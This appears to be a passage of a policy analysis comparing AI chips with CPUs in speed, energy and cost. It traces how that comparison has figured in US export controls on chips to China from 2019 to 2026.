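The forecaster's doubts about a thousandfold gain from a GPU to a TPU look justified. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI chips and no CPUs. The GPUs were Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. The others were Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi, SambaNova's SN-40, Groq's inference chip and the Cerebras CS-3, a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer. The researchers ran Llama models and individual operations. They measured power on every platform except the TPU, though for SambaNova they had to use the older SN-30.

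Running Llama-3.1-8B with few requests at a time, the CS-3 took 23 percent as long per token as the H100, Groq took 30 percent and the SN-40 took 49 percent. This made the specialised chips about two to four times faster.

The CS-3's energy advantage over Nvidia's H100 depends on how busy it is. On paper, the CS-3 needs 54 percent of the H100's power for the same peak speed. But it draws 80 percent of its full power when idle, compared with 20 percent for the GPUs. While generating tokens, it draws full power, whereas the GPUs draw only 50 or 60 percent of theirs. The CS-3 uses the same energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s when it is busy 34 percent of the time. Golden and colleagues calculated energy by assuming that each chip drew its peak power for the whole run, so their results are approximate.

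The best platform varied with batch size, input length and model size. The researchers modeled each chip's performance to explore those combinations because their hardware could not run them all. For Llama-3.1-70B with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the CS-3 had the best balance of speed and energy at small batch sizes, but the SN-40, MI300X, H100 and TPU became better choices as batches grew. With the larger Llama-3.1-405B, the H100 and MI300X were competitive with the CS-3 even at a batch size of one.

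Memory explains part of this. The CS-3 and Groq chips keep weights in very fast on-chip memory, but each Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model must therefore be spread over hundreds of Groq chips, and Groq no longer ranks among the best once the calculation includes the time those chips spend exchanging data.

Individual operations gave much larger ratios than whole models, so a chip that is hundreds of times better at one operation can be only a few times better at running a model. Groq was 14 times faster than the H100 at matrix multiplication and up to 300 times faster at reciprocal square roots, though on the latter it drew up to 35 times as much power as other chips. The CS-3 used 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system to move data 161 millimetres, but that figure needs checking because the published formula divides power by time, and energy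 is power multiplied by time.

The difference in cost-effectiveness is also modest. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. That ratio overstates the TPU's advantage because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU.

### How fast AI chips have improved

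Epoch AI's figure of a 200-fold gain in performance from the P100 to the GB300 weights each operation by its number of bits, so a chip that does four times as many operations at a quarter of the precision shows no gain. The figure would be larger if every operation counted equally.

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, but then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up more of the spending. These figures use peak speeds, which may understate the gains for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, based on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

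Efficiency has grown more slowly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the peak performance per watt of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34 times a year from 2019 to 2025, counting the power used for cooling and other equipment. At that rate it doubles every 2.4 years, close to the 2.6 years behind CSET's conversion. For individual chips, Epoch AI gives a growth rate of about 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 2.7 years means growing 29 percent a year. The slower rate better fits Epoch AI's example of the B200, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier.

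The growth rate for AI chips alone is not enough to tell whether CPUs are falling further behind. Pilz and colleagues compare their growth rate of 1.34 with 1.31 for the most efficient machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, but many of those machines also contain GPUs. Citing earlier work, they also state that AI chips have outpaced CPUs.

Intel's results suggest that the gap narrowed for one network, the image classifier ResNet50. Intel's server CPUs became 15 times faster at running it in the four years after the company's first MLPerf submission in 2021. The peak speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6 times a year, or about 6.6 times over four years. If AI chips sped up on ResNet50 only as much as their peak speeds rose, Intel narrowed the gap in speed by a factor of about two. The efficiency gap narrowed by less if the power use of CPUs rose faster than that of AI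 chips. Some of Intel's gain probably came from adding the matrix unit, which it can do only once.

### Design or process node

These growth rates reflect both better designs and smaller transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, separates the two effects and finds that moving from a 12 nm process to 3 nm speeds up deep learning by at most 2.9 times, short of the eightfold gain that Moore's law would suggest.

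The reason is that smaller transistors speed up only part of the work. Suppose a 12 nm chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on operations limited by memory bandwidth and 10 percent on other delays. At 3 nm, 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it does not depend on the process node. If the other delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, then

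time at 3 nm = 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.34 of the original

and the chip is 2.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would bring the gain to only 3.3 times. A check against real chips supports the method, though it tends to be optimistic. For the step from Nvidia's V100 to the A100, it predicted gains of 1.8 to 2.4 times on six networks, and the measured gains were 1.2 to 2.2 times.

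The article then compares Nvidia's GPUs with a specialised 12 nm design called Galileo. A version of Galileo with about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100 was 2.5 times faster at inference and 2.2 times faster at training, and about six to seven times as efficient. Against the 5 nm H100, a larger version was 1.4 times faster at inference and 1.1 times faster at training, though still at least three times as efficient. The H100 outperformed it at training BERT, a language model. To match the H100's peak speed, Galileo would have to be larger than any chip manufacturers can print in one piece.

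Galileo exists only as a simulation, while the GPU results come from real hardware with mature software. The article calls software a significant hurdle for new designs, and Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half to get a Llama model running on nine racks of Groq chips. A real Galileo would probably lose some of its lead, and its speed lead over the H100 is already small. The result for the A100 is more robust and suggests that a better design can make up for one or two generations of manufacturing. But a company with access to 5 nm manufacturing could use it for the specialised design and have both advantages. The article also doesn't test Khan's factor of at least 10 for old technology, since a 12 nm chip is state-of-the-art by Khan's definition.

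## The estimate in the case for chip export controls, 2019 to 2026

CSET's estimate was one step in an argument about China's access to advanced chips:

1. Leading AI systems need enormous amounts of computation.
2. The same computation costs orders of magnitude more on CPUs, or on chips made with old technology.
3. Firms in the United States and a few allied democracies control the production of advanced AI chips.
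4. Those governments can therefore limit who builds leading AI by limiting the supply of chips, or of the machines that make them.

The estimate supports only the second premise, but the argument fails without that premise. If CPUs could do the work at twice the cost, a country cut off from AI chips could buy CPUs instead. For the first premise, Khan points out that the computation used to train leading systems had doubled every few months since 2012. For the third, he notes that only 8.5 percent of the world's chip-making capacity could produce state-of-the-art chips, and that US, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of it. Khan and Mann left it to other CSET papers to discuss which part of the supply chain to control.

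### Equipment before chips

The case for chip export controls predates the CSET estimate. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) wrote that training a system such as DeepMind's AlphaZero could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips and "orders of magnitude more" on less specialised ones. He proposed controlling photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced type, and Nikon of Japan was its only competitor in the next most advanced. Khan expected that without these machines and other US and Japanese equipment, China's factories would eventually be limited to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips used 16 nm or smaller.

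He expected equipment controls to make China dependent on US and allied chips for its most demanding AI work, and he did not propose cutting off China's supply of chips. He also listed the risks: equipment makers would lose revenue, some might move to countries without controls, and China might retaliate.

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, considered chipmaking equipment a high priority but AI chips "not yet a promising target", because controlling chips first would push China to make its own. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When US controls kept Intel's Xeon processors out of it, China used a locally designed processor, possibly made with imported equipment, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost the sale, and the Chinese chip industry gained the income and experience.

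In an April 2020 brief, Khan added the range of 10 to 1,000 and the combined figure of 100 to 10,000. Khan called state-of-the-art AI chips and their supply chains strategic assets, and said that a concerted effort could keep China from producing such chips for at least a decade. The manufacturing factor in the combined figure supports controls on equipment, while the gap between AI chips and CPUs supports controls on the chips themselves.

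A later CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, again recommended "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence". US law on chip exports at the time was close to this recommendation. Khan (2020) found in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that the general list of controlled goods covered FPGAs but not GPUs, and was unclear on ASICs for AI. Most Chinese companies could therefore buy GPUs, the chips most used for training, though Huawei and certain other buyers faced much stricter rules.

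### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), went further than CSET's early papers, which had recommended continuing to sell chips to China. Flynn had recommended controlling equipment first, but the rule restricted chips and equipment at the same time.

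The chip control applied only to chips that met a minimum processing speed and, as the law firm Covington (2022) explained, could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay within these limits, and the chip matched the restricted H100 in performance. The think tank CSIS (2025) quotes the bureau's own assessment that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

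The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those conditions and extended the controls to more countries. It relies on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillion operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and either rate gives a TPP of 36,000. The density limit stops a designer from dividing a powerful chip into several small ones that each fall below the TPP limit.

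A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The rule created an expedited procedure for a second group of chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, these chips have either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP |
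|---|---|---|
| Sapphire Rapids CPU, vector unit only | 18 × 16 | 288 |
| Sapphire Rapids CPU, matrix unit | 144 × 16 | 2,304 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is just below 2,400, and its density, on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, is 2.9, just below 3.2. But TPP measures only arithmetic, and the H20 kept its fast memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for generating text. The US government restricted the H20 in 2025. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, objected that the restriction went too far and put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion.

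The 2023 rule justifies the controls by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons, surveillance and military AI. Neither its introduction nor the preamble to the rule that followed in January 2026 cites CSET's estimate, so these texts don't show that officials relied on it.

### Sales and remote access in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell somewhat older chips to China. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny license applications for these chips. They now review applications case by case when the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B200 is well above the TPP limit.

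The exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount of the same product that US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each shipment. The buyer also has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on rented computing. The rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. The bureau's stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to keep companies from getting round the chip controls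 through data centres in third countries.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

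In December 2026, then, exporters can apply to sell H200s to China with some prospect of approval, but should expect a refusal for B200s.

### CPUs that cross the thresholds

The rules apply to any chip that does enough arithmetic, and some CPUs now do. In 2024 CSET reported on an analysis of more than 900 chip products. It found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 may need a full licence for China, and that 13 Intel Xeon CPUs may need an expedited one. Tesla built the D1 to train neural networks, but the Xeons are ordinary server processors with a matrix unit.

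The bureau probably did not intend this. Its list of chips that the rule was meant to cover leaves out CPUs, while its list for a separate anti-terrorism control includes them. CPU makers also seldom publish operations per second, so exporters have to calculate the figure from the number of cores, the operations each core performs per clock cycle and the clock speed. The rules do not specify whether to use the normal clock speed or the faster boost speed.

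Newer CPUs have an even higher TPP. If Granite Rapids' reported 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second is for one CPU, its TPP is 6,272, well above the threshold for a full licence. If it is for a server with two CPUs, each has a TPP of 3,136 and may fall under the expedited procedure, depending on its density.

CSET has also changed its terminology. In 2020 it contrasted AI chips with CPUs, but in its 2024 analysis it counts a CPU as an AI chip if it speeds up AI work. A licensing rule based on TPP can still work, because it doesn't need to distinguish CPUs from AI chips. But the argument that buyers without AI chips must fall back on far slower CPUs weakens as CPUs gain the circuits used in AI chips.

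Exempting CPUs would give China more chips for inference, so it could move some of its scarce AI chips from inference to training. If the bureau keeps controlling CPUs, CSET expects US designers to sell China versions with the matrix unit turned off. That would restore much of the old contrast between CPUs and AI chips. Continued controls could also drive Chinese customers to domestic CPU makers such as Loongson and away from Intel, which earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China.

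### Substitutes other than CPUs

Even at the low end of CSET's range, a training run that costs $100 million on AI chips would cost $1 billion on CPUs, so CPUs are a poor way around the controls. But the conclusion that controls can limit who builds leading AI also depends on every other substitute being poor, and the estimate covers only CPUs.

Slightly older AI chips are a much better substitute. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the H200 with the B300, a flagship of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It was published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposes large sales. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 offers about 70 percent of the B300's performance per dollar. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match a US training cluster for about 50 percent more money, so the $100 million run would cost about $150 million.

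Chinese AI chips are not far behind the H200 on paper. The H200 has 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025, and 16 percent more processing power per dollar. On those figures, the run would cost roughly $170 million on Huawei's chips. The real cost would be higher because, as IFP points out, the software for Huawei's chips is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

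Huawei's larger problem is quantity. IFP estimated that China's AI chip production, measured by computing power, would be only 1 to 4 percent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Chinese factories can't produce enough advanced processors and memory. This shortage supports Khan's 2019 case for controlling equipment, but it has little to do with how much better AI chips are than CPUs.

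Companies can also get around controls on shipments by renting access to chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, called cloud computing a path of least resistance for restricted companies. A company could also evade a limit like the one the bureau adopted in November by splitting a job among clusters. If it used ten, the limit might have to be ten times lower to catch the job, and a lower limit would subject more ordinary customers to monitoring.

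According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, they would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in ten halvings, or less than seven years, compared with the 26 years CSET gave for CPU improvement. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach the rival's present level in about 27 months if it had access to the same algorithms and added no chips.

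### What critics and defenders disagree about

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and countries also compete on how widely they use AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its US rivals.

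RAND draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Laboratories with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train stronger models and run more experiments, so they can keep their lead even when everyone becomes more efficient. DeepSeek also said it had trained its V3 model on H800s, which the 2022 rule did not cover, and its founder said the embargo on advanced chips was the company's main constraint. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory can do without good AI chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

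RAND and Chatham House are partly judging the controls by different goals. If the goal is to keep a US lead, RAND's reply is a good one, since efficiency gains help both sides. If the goal is to keep China from ever reaching some dangerous capability, the controls can only delay it, because computing requirements are falling. Chatham House's point about enforcement holds in either case, and RAND supports it by reporting that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies for Huawei. Chatham House would keep export controls but add limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud.

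The dispute over the H200 is about how it compares with other AI chips. IFP finds that Blackwell systems range from no better than the H200 to five times better per dollar at inference, depending on the task. Nvidia advertises them as 30 times better, which makes the H200 look harmless to sell, but IFP finds that this figure compares a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for the H200 and ignores the difference in price. If laboratories learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't process directly, the H200 would offer only 20 percent as much training performance per dollar as the B300.

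IFP also estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. ITIF argued in 2025 that US chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, and that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, much as Flynn had warned. IFP responds that China will expand its chip industry whether or not it can buy from Nvidia, so sales would add to China's supply of chips and do little to slow that expansion.

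Few H200s have reached China so far. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported that the United States had already approved sales. Tang and Tran pointed out in February that Beijing was also limiting imports, in some cases by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

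This counts against IFP's expectation that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers if they could. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, when Chinese chips already dominated the domestic market. Each company's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The chips kept outside do not count as imports but would still add to the two companies' computing power.
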